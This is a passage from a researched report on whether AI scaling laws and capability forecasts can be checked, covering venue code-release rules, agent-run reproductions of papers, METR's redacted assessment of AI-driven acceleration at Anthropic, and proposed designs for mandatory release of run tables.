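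They fitted the curve to one period's models and checked it on the next period's, about three months later. On four of the six tests, the share of new models under the curve was within 2 percentage points of the target. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve. The estimated ceiling for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 per cent to 94 per cent between the earliest and latest models, so an early forecast based on size alone would have been far too low.

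The stability of the other tests is also only partly reassuring. On MMLU-Pro, one of the four stable tests, the ceiling for that model size rose from 15 to 52 per cent over the same span. Small changes between neighbouring periods can add up, and later models of the same size may have used more compute. Zhang and colleagues also checked each curve only within the range of budgets it was fitted to, so the checks provide little evidence about larger runs.

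Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), similarly combines many tests into one scale. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index can draw on far more tests than METR's approach, but a point on it has no everyday meaning, unlike an hour of human work. Ho and colleagues also estimated that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient every year. Such estimates subtract the effect of compute from total progress, so outsiders who overestimate a company's compute will underestimate the progress from its algorithms. Zhang and colleagues used Epoch's scores for closed models. Epoch's model database and test results are public, but it can't release training budgets that companies never disclosed.

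### Forecasts built on judgement

Some forecasts are simulations whose main inputs are opinions. The best-known is probably the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. The team released the code. One version of the model extends METR's trend but lets each doubling of the time horizon take 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T, all the later ones together take a limited time:

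$$T + 0.9\,T + 0.81\,T + \dots = 10\,T$$

If T is 131 days, METR's figure, the horizon becomes infinite in 3.6 years, whether it starts at a second or a day. With a speed-up of 5 per cent instead of 10, this takes 7.2 years, and with no speed-up it never happens. The blogger titotal reviewed the code in June 2025 and criticised this feature among others. The forecasters replied, revised parts of the model, and have since replaced it with the AI Futures Model.

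| Forecast | Current version | Public | Missing, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | 1.1, with new tasks added in November 2026 | Code, results, task lengths | Most tasks, to keep them out of training data |
| Epoch's Capabilities Index | Introduced in 2025 | Test scores, model database | Closed models' compute, which companies don't disclose |
| Ruan and colleagues | 2024 paper | Model list, compute estimates | Closed models' compute |
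| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 paper | Proteus-2k | Closed models' compute |
| *AI 2027* timelines model | Replaced by the AI Futures Model | Simulation code | Evidence for inputs that are opinions |

The *AI 2027* code let an outsider find out which input most affects the forecast, as released code should. Rerunning it confirms only that the forecast follows from the forecasters' opinions. It can't show whether the 10 per cent figure is right, because no dataset contains that number and careful people can reasonably disagree about it.

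Besides a median date, forecasters can publish each person's estimates before averaging, the exact wording of the question, the reasons given at the time, and a rule for deciding later who was right. The rule is probably the most valuable of these, because a dated forecast with a clear test can be publicly shown to be wrong, as Delphi's registered loss prediction could have been.

Forecasts based on measurements also rely on judgement. METR timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. By its own analysis, about 80 per cent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The contributor who reanalysed the data found that METR's file listed the easy version of the contributed task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. The contributor could find this error only because METR had published its estimates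 along with its measurements.

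## What do conferences and journals require, and do such rules work?

The leading machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to release code and run tables with an ordinary scaling paper, but don't require it. NeurIPS also makes authors state whether they have done so. Evidence from other sciences suggests that encouragement does little and that compulsory deposit makes far more data available. Even then, many papers' results can't be reproduced from the deposited files.

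Publication rules come in four strengths:

- **Encouragement** leaves the decision to the authors.
- **A required statement** makes authors declare what they have released, but "nothing" is an acceptable answer.
- **A required deposit** makes release a condition of publication.
- **A rerun check** means that someone runs the code and compares its output with the paper before publication.

### The current rules

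The table covers the main track and the evaluations and datasets track of NeurIPS, two other large conferences (ICML and ICLR), and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

| Venue | Code and data | Required statement about them | Must reviewers look at them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Encouraged | Yes, in a checklist | No |
| NeurIPS 2026, evaluations and datasets track | Deposit required for new datasets and reusable software, otherwise encouraged | Yes, in a checklist | Authors must give them access |
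| ICML 2026 | Encouraged, and counted in the decision | No | No |
| ICLR 2027 | Encouraged | No, only recommended | No |
| TMLR | Encouraged | No | No |

None of these rules for authors provides for rerunning the code to check the results, but some social science journals do this. The American Economic Association's data editor has checked authors' code and data before publication since 2019, and the *American Journal of Political Science* began verifying results a few years earlier.

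NeurIPS accepts up to 100 megabytes of supporting files, which is enough space for thousands of run tables. But it tells reviewers that they needn't read these files, and that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper. ICML goes a little further and considers whether code is available, but its reviewers may also ignore the files.

Two conference practices could help outsiders more than the rules on code do. In 2026, ICML began publishing the original submission of every accepted paper, including the supplementary files, so a run table that authors upload for reviewers now becomes public. During ICLR's discussion period, anyone with an account can comment on a submission under their own name, so an outsider could ask for the run table before the acceptance decision.

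Conferences in neighbouring fields have similar rules. IJCAI, a general AI conference, expects results to be reproducible in principle but doesn't strictly require code. The *Open Science Policies* of ICSE, a software-engineering conference, call for a data availability section in every paper and state that the review process is the same whether or not authors share anything.

### What the rules mean for a set of coefficients

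Under the NeurIPS checklist guidelines, which Wang and colleagues reprint at the end of their scaling paper, papers "cannot be rejected simply for not including code" unless the code is "central to the contribution", as it is for a new open-source benchmark.

There is a good argument that code is central to a paper whose main result is five coefficients, because the coefficients are the output of the analysis code. But a scaling law, unlike a benchmark, is not something that other people will run. NeurIPS makes the same distinction in its evaluations and datasets track, which requires code for a reusable tool but not for an analytical or empirical study described in enough detail. Most reviewers would probably put a scaling law in the second group. The exception also mentions only code, so it gives them no clear basis for insisting on a run table.

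NeurIPS requires every paper to offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility", which can be a set of detailed instructions. Instructions work well for a new algorithm, which a reader can program from a description. But to follow the instructions for a scaling study, a reader would have to train hundreds of models, even though a table of the original training runs would be enough to check the fit. DeepMind relied on instructions when it declined to release Chinchilla's code and data in 2022, and it could do the same under the 2026 rules.

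Research on forecasting gives another reason to doubt written instructions. *Reproducibility in forecasting research*, by Boylan, Goodwin and colleagues, tested such instructions and appeared in 2015 in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, which has long encouraged authors to share data and code. Two teams independently tried to reproduce an influential paper on seasonal forecasts, before and after asking its authors for clarification. The teams' results roughly matched each other but not the original paper's, and the differences affected the conclusions about when the method works.

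At NeurIPS, whether a team must release its training runs can depend more on the track it chooses than on the content of its study. If it submits the runs as a new dataset, it must make them available to reviewers, and to the public if the paper is accepted. The conference can reject the paper without review if the files are missing. If the same team submits the fitted law to the main track, it can keep the runs private.

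The checklist also depends on authors answering accurately. Wang and colleagues answered in question 5 that their code and data are open, but in question 13 that the paper introduces no new code or data. Their main experiment used an industrial corpus. These answers are hard to reconcile. They may just be slips, but reviewers have no duty to check them against the files.

### Work that no venue governs

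Many influential scaling results never went through a conference or journal. Kaplan and colleagues released their 2020 study as a preprint, and Meta published its Llama 3 scaling law in a company report. Of the four papers with the largest training budgets in the survey by Li and colleagues, only Chinchilla appeared at a conference.

A stricter NeurIPS rule would have applied to Chinchilla but not to the study it corrected. It might also have led DeepMind to skip the conference, since a preprint was enough to make the result famous. Marin, on the other hand, released Delphi's logs and checkpoints although no conference required it.

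### Do rules get materials released?

Evidence from machine learning itself suggests that encouraging code release works, but this evidence is weak. The share of NeurIPS papers with code rose from about half to about three quarters in 2019, when the conference introduced a code policy, a checklist and a challenge to reproduce its papers. The policy encouraged code release but didn't require it. Its effect is hard to isolate because the three measures started together, there was no comparison group, and sharing code was becoming more common anyway.

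The rate is now somewhat higher. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues took a random sample of 100 empirical papers from the 2025 main track and found code for 87, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The 2019 figure covered all accepted papers, including theoretical ones that may have had no code to share, so the true increase is probably smaller than it looks.

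Other sciences offer better comparisons between recommending data sharing and requiring it. In *Mandated data archiving greatly improves access to research data*, Vines, Andrew and colleagues (2013) looked for the data behind papers that had all used the same genetic analysis. Data was barely easier to find for papers in journals that only recommended archiving than for those in journals with no policy. When journals required authors to archive their data and state where it was, the odds of finding it online were almost 1,000 times as high as with no policy. Odds ratios become very large when one rate is near zero and the other near 100 per cent, so this doesn't mean 1,000 times as many datasets. The journals chose their own policies, and those with strict rules may have attracted authors who were more willing to share data.

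A before-and-after study of a single journal avoids some of this problem. The psychology journal *Cognition* made open data compulsory in 2015, and the rule worked, although about half the papers still fell short of it. *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility* (Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues, 2018) compared 417 papers from before the change with 174 from after it. The share with a statement that data was available rose from 25 to 78 per cent. Some of those datasets were missing, incomplete or impossible to understand, but the share of all papers with data that looked reusable rose from about 6 to 49 per cent.

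Authors who promise to share data on request often don't. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, requested data for 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had stated that they would share it, and received it for about 7 per cent. The journal *Science* did better with a rule, introduced in 2011, that authors must make data and code available to readers. Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018), in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, tried to get the data and code for 204 papers published under the rule and succeeded for 44 per cent.

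A scaling team might well share data more readily than the average biomedical author, since a table of training runs contains no patient records. But people change jobs and lose files, and a company may have stopped caring about a model it no longer sells.

### Do the released materials reproduce the results?

Deposits can rise without an equal rise in reproducible results. Stodden and colleagues got materials for 44 per cent of the *Science* papers but estimated that they could reproduce the findings of only 26 per cent. Hardwicke and colleagues tried to recalculate the main numbers in 35 of the *Cognition* papers with reusable data. They succeeded completely for 22, but needed the authors' help for half of those.

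The same gap appears at the conference Medical Imaging with Deep Learning, whose subject is closer to scaling research. In 2021 the conference added fields for code and data links to its submission form. *Reproducibility of the Methods in Medical Imaging with Deep Learning* (2022) assessed every full paper the conference had accepted since 2018. More papers were linking to code, but the quality of the repositories hadn't improved, and only 22 per cent of all the papers had a repository that the assessors considered good enough to repeat the work.

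Released code often doesn't run. For *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (2022), Trisovic, Lau and colleagues ran more than 9,000 files of code in R, a statistical language, from the Harvard Dataverse repository. About 74 per cent stopped with an error. Automatically fixing common problems, such as file paths that existed only on the author's computer, reduced this to 56 per cent.

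The best evidence that a rule can make more results reproducible comes from *Management Science*, which has required authors to disclose data and code since 2019. For *Reproducibility in Management Science* (2024), Fišar, Greiner and colleagues recruited more than 700 reviewers to rerun the analyses in nearly 500 of the journal's papers. Before the rule, 12 per cent of papers came with materials, and reviewers could fully or largely reproduce 55 per cent of those, or about 7 per cent of all papers. Under the rule, they reproduced 68 per cent of all papers. Most of the rest failed because reviewers couldn't get the data, which often belonged to a company. When reviewers had the data, hardware and software they needed, they reproduced over 95 per cent of papers.

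This improvement is too large to come only from a general trend towards openness. Authors who had shared their materials voluntarily were presumably more careful than average, yet reviewers reproduced fewer of their papers. Compulsory deposit may therefore improve the quality of the files as well as their number, perhaps because authors prepare them while the work is fresh and know that someone will look at them.

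Reproducing a result also doesn't show that it is right. For *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues organised checks of 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals, which generally require code and data. Over 85 per cent of the results were fully reproducible, but about a quarter of the papers had coding errors beyond missing packages or broken file paths. Chinchilla's parametric fit would have fallen into both groups. Rerunning DeepMind's code on its data would presumably have stopped early again and given the published coefficients. A rerun catches an error like this only if the checker also changes the settings.

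A scaling-law fit should still be easier to reproduce than most of this work. It needs one small table, a short program and a standard optimiser, whereas a psychology dataset may have hundreds of unlabelled columns. If venues required researchers to deposit only the run table and analysis code, the reproduction rate would probably be closer to the 95 per cent from *Management Science* than to the 26 per cent from *Science*. This estimate doesn't extend to training code, which depends on particular chips, software versions and a corpus that may have disappeared.

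### Credit for checking

NeurIPS has also tried to make reproducing published results more rewarding. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which Joelle Pineau started at ICLR in 2018, becomes an official NeurIPS track in December 2026. In NeurIPS's announcement, *MLRC 2026*, the organisers acknowledge that the field's usual emphasis on novelty gives reproduction studies little reward.

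The new track wouldn't cover many of the checks that mattered most for scaling laws. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires a study to concern work published since 2025 in a top machine-learning conference or journal. This rules out studies of Chinchilla, which is too old, and of Kaplan's preprint and Meta's Llama 3 report, which never appeared at such a venue. Even on this track, sharing code is only "strongly recommended".

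TMLR, which has to accept each paper first, also expects more than a rerun. Its *Acceptance Criteria* say that reviewers could reject, for example, a class report that repeats a paper's experiments without any wider lesson. This is reasonable for a journal, but it leaves few places to report that refitting a scaling law gave the published numbers. That probably adds to the excess of failures among published checks.

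### Checks by AI agents

Checking takes much less work now that AI agents can read and run research code. Iversen and colleagues built AuditOwl, an agent that compares a paper's claims with its repository, and used it on the 87 NeurIPS papers with code. After a second pass to remove weak findings, it reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high severity. Most were missing code or differences between what the paper described and what the code did.

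AuditOwl found the code behind every result it traced for only 8 of the 100 papers, although 87 had released code. It may have missed some code, so the share of complete releases could be higher than 8 per cent. But its reports seem fairly reliable. Eleven machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of them and judged 1.7 per cent to be wrong and another 8.3 per cent trivial. The review shows that AuditOwl raises few false alarms, but it didn't measure how many errors AuditOwl misses.

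AuditOwl checks for discrepancies like the Chinchilla bug, a mismatch between the paper's formula and the code. But an agent would also have needed the run table to find out that the bug mattered.

A larger experiment in the summer of 2026 had agents rerun papers as well as read them. In Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, participants chose a paper from the conference, had a coding agent test its claims, and published a log of the work for an automated judge to assess. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reported the results:

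| Outcome | Papers | Share of 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | About 1,140 | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | About 510 | 23% |
| Different teams reached conflicting results | 242 | 11% |

The 1,221 participants produced all this in 19 days, much faster than human reviewers could have alone. But the 12 per cent isn't a reproducibility rate for the conference, because participants picked their own papers and many cases were inconclusive due to missing materials or tests on too small a scale. Some of the agents' supposed falsifications also turned out to be wrong when people reviewed them. Still, when the organisers contacted authors, several confirmed the problems and began correcting their papers.

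Replication doesn't necessarily require the largest models. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that directs other coding agents. It did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it hadn't trained on. An automated judge scored the attempts against a list of criteria and, according to Hughes, agreed with human assessments. A high score on such a list is weaker evidence of replication than matching the original coefficients to three decimal places, which can be checked when the result is a scaling law.

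To protect authors' unpublished work, NeurIPS forbids reviewers to share submitted code with any language model it hasn't approved. Rules like this limit the use of agents during review, so for now most automated checks will be run by authors before submission or by anyone after publication. ICML's decision to publish supplementary files makes checks after publication easier.

Cheap agents make a required deposit more useful because they can refit a run table within minutes of publication, when it would once have gone unread. They help much less when a paper provides only instructions, because the models must then be retrained. Hugging Face gave each of the first 750 participants 20 dollars of computing credit. At the price that Czech and colleagues used, this buys about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to retrain the first four models in the invented table but not the fifth. It is about one eightieth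 of the compute for a single run at Chinchilla's largest IsoFLOP budget.

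## Should release be mandatory for research that supports forecasts?

There is a strong case for requiring researchers to release the run table and analysis code when others will use their results to forecast AI progress. The case for requiring training code, checkpoints or training text is much weaker, because most objections to release concern those items. The question is hardest for forecasts that rest on a company's internal records, because no conference has authority over those records and companies have real reasons to keep some of them private.

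### Reasons for a rule

People will act on a forecast for 2035 long before anyone can score it. Until then, outsiders can check only the data and reasoning behind it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a related argument about the outside groups that assess AI companies. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts that readers have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. Evaluators should therefore, in Cotra's view, publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra proposes this as a scientific norm, which is weaker than a legal duty.

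Checking a forecast's inputs doesn't test its extrapolation, so a reproducible curve can still be wrong about 2035. A registered forecast like Delphi's tests the curve directly, but Delphi's longest test was a 300-fold extrapolation, and forecasts for the next decade often go further. When a registered forecast fails, public data makes it much easier to find out why.

Errors can spread after publication, as DeepMind's faulty Chinchilla coefficients did. Outsiders found that error without a rule requiring release, but only because they managed to extract the data from a figure. A later correction won't reach everyone who has already copied a number, which is a reason to require release on the day of publication.

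Researchers who need other teams' data have the most concrete case for mandatory release. Bryant and Liu had to leave Kaplan's runs out of their tests, and several teams have spent time extracting data from published figures. AI agents are making that work easier, which weakens the argument, but they can't recover runs that were never plotted, and Chinchilla has at least 155 of those.

Open projects such as Marin show that release is practical. A run table is a small file, and a team must already have one to fit its curve. Documenting the columns and explaining the dropped runs might take a day or two, plus time for legal review at a company.

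Public decisions may also depend on the results, as AI companies now argue themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* argues that the public needs more information as the world considers slowing AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on loss and not cross one until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. A company's distance from such a limit would depend on how it measured loss, so someone outside the company would have to check the measurement.

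That person could be an auditor with private access, in which case the public might not need the data. METR's recent work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good test of how well private auditing serves people who rely on the result.

### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a METR team worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

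METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Two years of progress at the old pace would take about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 12 months at twice and 8 months at three times.

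Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR writes that the redactions covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The main evidence that remains public is a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny also lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

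METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is only a little narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 from the public index. Readers therefore probably lose fairly little information about how fast Anthropic's models have been improving, but they lose much more about why, and about whether the pace will last. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, better AI could speed up progress further, whereas a speed-up from one-off changes could fade. The redacted material on algorithmic progress and bottlenecks bears directly on whether the pace will last, which is the question forecasters most need to answer.

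According to METR, much of the redacted evidence also has several plausible interpretations, and neither its staff nor Anthropic's researchers are sure how to combine it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because conclusions drawn from ambiguous data depend on the analyst, as they do with scaling fits. A trusted summary would be almost as good as the data if all the data supported the same conclusion.

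Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a summary can leave out. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

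The public wording was accurate, much as 0.28 is an accurate rounding of Chinchilla's 0.2849, but a forecaster would treat "less than 2" very differently from "1.97, possibly more". With access to the private version, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

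The terms of access had improved since October, when METR reviewed another part of the same risk report and Anthropic could veto the whole review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions, but they had seen only the company's internal risk report. In November, METR had much deeper access and the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material. The deeper access probably made its conclusion better informed, but it also made the conclusion harder for anyone else to check.

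### How much compute Claude models used

Secrecy also leads forecasters who have no access to make errors. Jared Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

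Such overestimates make the progress from better methods look too small. Suppose last year's methods would need 18 times last year's compute to match a new model. If the company used three times as much compute, better methods account for the remaining factor of six. An outsider who overestimates the new model's compute threefold will attribute a factor of nine to compute and only two to better methods. That outsider will then overestimate how much progress would slow if spending on compute leveled off.

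If the estimates were too high by the same factor for every Claude model, the error would cancel out in comparisons among those models, but not in comparisons with other companies' models. An upper limit of 10²⁶ FLOP isn't enough to tell whether the error is the same for every Claude model. Forecasters would need at least a rounded figure for each one.

Publishing the limit seems to have done Anthropic little harm, although only seven weeks earlier its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given compute as an example of commercially sensitive information. A rival could use a rounded total to estimate what a model cost to train, but would learn almost nothing from it about how to build the model. Readers currently have to take on trust METR's claim that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and a rounded total would help them judge it.

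### The objections, tested against each kind of release

The table gives a rough judgment of how strong each objection is for each item.

| Objection | Coefficients | Run table | Analysis code | Training code | Checkpoints | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrecy | Weak | Weak for small runs, moderate for the largest | Weak | Strong | Strong for large models | Strong |
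| Speeding up other developers | Weak | Weak to moderate | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
| Licensing, copyright and privacy | None | None | None | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Burden on small teams | None | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Weak for small models | Strong |
| Companies may publish nothing | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Strong | Strong | Strong |

**Commercial secrecy.** Anthropic says that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. DeepMind called all of Chinchilla's code and data "proprietary". But a table of training runs lists only model sizes, token counts and losses, not the model design, optimiser settings or mix of training text. A rival also can't simply adopt the coefficients, since they may change with the training text and method. It would have to do its own runs, and Delphi's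 81 small runs cost at most about $14,000.

The objection is stronger for the largest runs. At the price Czech and colleagues used, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about 5.6 million dollars, so its result could be worth something to a competitor. But leaving such runs out of the table would defeat the purpose, because long extrapolations depend on them most.

Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to avoid speeding up other developers. Unlike commercial secrecy, this reason appeals to the public interest, because faster rivals would leave everyone less time to make AI safe. It also conflicts with one of Cotra's reasons for openness. Cotra points out that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish, since legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately. But the publications that inform a rival's safety team can also help the people building its next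 model.

How much a release speeds up rivals depends on whether it shows them what to do. When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, the acknowledged drawback was that competitors would see more clearly where the company stands. That helps them less than an explanation of how to lower the loss would. A rival could learn which lines of research are productive from estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, so Anthropic's objection is more plausible for METR's evidence than for an ordinary run table. A run table with a column for each new training trick would be closer to METR's evidence.

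Outsiders can't check the stated reason for the redactions. Anthropic alone decided what to redact, and the redactions also protect its commercial lead. A second evaluator could review disputed redactions and say publicly whether the stated reason holds.

Licensing, copyright and privacy are good reasons to withhold a corpus that contains books or people's posts. They can also be reasons to withhold checkpoints, since models sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on. They don't apply to a run table, which contains no text. When a corpus can't be released, programs that rebuild it from public sources, like Delphi's, are a partial solution.

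A release mandate could burden small teams. Cotra concedes that evaluators have limited capacity and must allow for redactions. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Training code is often tied to one group's computers, and cleaning it up can take weeks. Preparing the run table and fitting program takes much less work. Universities release analysis code more often than companies do, so a lack of staff doesn't seem to be the usual obstacle.

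**Companies may respond by publishing nothing.** This is probably the most serious objection to a strict rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions in METR's assessment but accepts them if they were necessary to get it. METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. If a company stopped publishing scaling results, outsiders would also lose the figures they digitise.

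Events in late 2026 suggest that companies also respond to each other's openness. On November 22, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thanks the company and adds, "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4, and Kaplan described this as responding in kind. But both releases were voluntary, and both companies were arguing for shared limits at the time, so this is weak evidence of how they would react to mandatory release.

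Outsiders can quickly use even a little data. On the day OpenAI's losses appeared, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took them as evidence that pretraining was still improving. Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published a fit with two straight lines, in which loss per token fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

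This fit has four adjustable numbers and only about a dozen points, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The losses were also measured on OpenAI's own code, which nobody else can use as a test. Most importantly, the 13 losses come without the matching model sizes, token counts and compute, so outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

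### Five ways to write a rule

| Design | What it secures | What it gives up | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or explain | A public reason for each missing item | Data from authors who give a reason | Conferences, journals and funders |
| Run table and analysis code only | A check of the fit by anyone | A check of the training behind the losses | The same bodies, and agencies that use the results |
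| Delayed release | A full check eventually | Checks while the forecast is new | An archive that already holds the files |
| Private access for an auditor | An expert check of sensitive evidence | Readers' ability to judge for themselves | A regulator, or the company by agreement |
| Normalised data | A check of exponents, intervals and trends | Absolute sizes and the recommended ratio | An auditor who has seen the original table |

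**Release or explain** borrows from British corporate governance, where companies either comply with a code or explain why they haven't. The NeurIPS checklist is close to this, but authors give one answer for code and data together. If they had to answer separately for each item, a copyright problem with the training text would no longer excuse a missing run table. DeepMind would have had to explain why a few hundred losses were proprietary. But authors could always answer "commercially sensitive", and evidence from other sciences suggests that compulsory deposit gets far more data released than rules that are easy to opt out of.

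For ordinary papers, the best rule is probably to require the run table and analysis code, since these two items provide most of the benefit of release and face the weakest objections. The rule would apply to any paper whose main result is a fitted law or trend. Besides N, D and final loss, it should require each model's width and depth, how the authors counted parameters, which text they measured loss on, and which runs they dropped. The rule wouldn't reveal problems in the training itself, such as a badly chosen learning rate.

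An equivalent rule for METR's assessment would cover the index scores and the program that fits their trend. Outsiders could then recompute the estimate of 1.9 and its alternatives. They still couldn't judge the estimate that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, because it rests partly on interviews and other evidence that a fitting program wouldn't contain.

**Delayed release** is the best answer to the secrecy objection, because training methods quickly become outdated. If better algorithms make training six times as efficient every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a two-year-old method needs 36 times as much compute as a current one for the same result. With a one-year delay, outsiders could have started checking Chinchilla's training runs in 2023, about a year before Epoch's reanalysis.

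But fast progress also makes delayed data less useful. OpenAI's loss began falling faster around February 2026, and under a one-year delay nobody outside the company would have seen this until 2027. Mowshowitz reads METR's findings as suggesting, on a naive extrapolation, that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year. If so, a one-year delay would release the evidence after the event it was supposed to help predict. Where a delay does make sense, authors should deposit the files at publication with an archive that will release them automatically, which is much better than a promise to share them later.

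**Private access for an auditor** is the only one of these designs that covers evidence like METR's, and it has uncovered problems. METR (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative in a risk report. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion on other grounds.

Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and the company can still require some redactions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this arrangement is too weak to count as oversight because METR has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors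 that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law.

The November assessment supports part of this criticism. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed both facts and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. Anthropic let METR publish an uncomfortable estimate, which also counts against the view that such audits are worthless.

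Auditing a scaling law would take days, compared with eleven weeks for METR's assessment. The auditor would refit the table of training runs under several settings and publish the range of coefficients, which requires far less judgment than deciding why a company is speeding up.

**Normalised data** is a compromise in which a company publishes its run table in relative units. It divides every model size by a secret number N₀ and every token count by another, D₀. With n = N/N₀ and d = D/D₀, the Chinchilla formula becomes

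$$L = E + \frac{A'}{n^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{d^{\beta}}, \qquad A' = \frac{A}{N_0^{\alpha}}, \qquad B' = \frac{B}{D_0^{\beta}}$$

E and the two exponents do not change, so outsiders can still check them, their intervals and the choice of formula. The company can also divide every loss by a constant without affecting the usual fit, because this shifts the logarithms of the predicted and observed losses by the same amount.

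Readers can no longer work out the best number of tokens per parameter from the table, since that depends on D₀/N₀, but they can still detect an error in an estimate of it. If DeepMind had published its runs and coefficients in relative units, outsiders could have worked out that the ratio implied by its fit was 3.2 times too high, without learning that the fit gave 59 when it should have given 18.

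If a normalised table includes one model whose real size and token count are public, anyone can work out both secret divisors. Normalising also makes it much harder to find problems that depend on absolute size, such as Kaplan's omission of the last layer. An auditor would also have to confirm that the company had used the same divisors throughout and had not left out awkward runs.

Comparisons between companies need a different kind of normalising. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose that two models predict a 1,000-character program equally well, with a total loss of 175. One splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 350:

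$$\frac{175}{250} = 0.70, \qquad \frac{175}{350} = 0.50$$

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 per token. A model with shorter tokens could seem far past this range even if it were only as good as a model with longer tokens. A company could also stay above a per-token limit by switching to longer tokens. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this problem, but companies would still have to measure loss on the same text.

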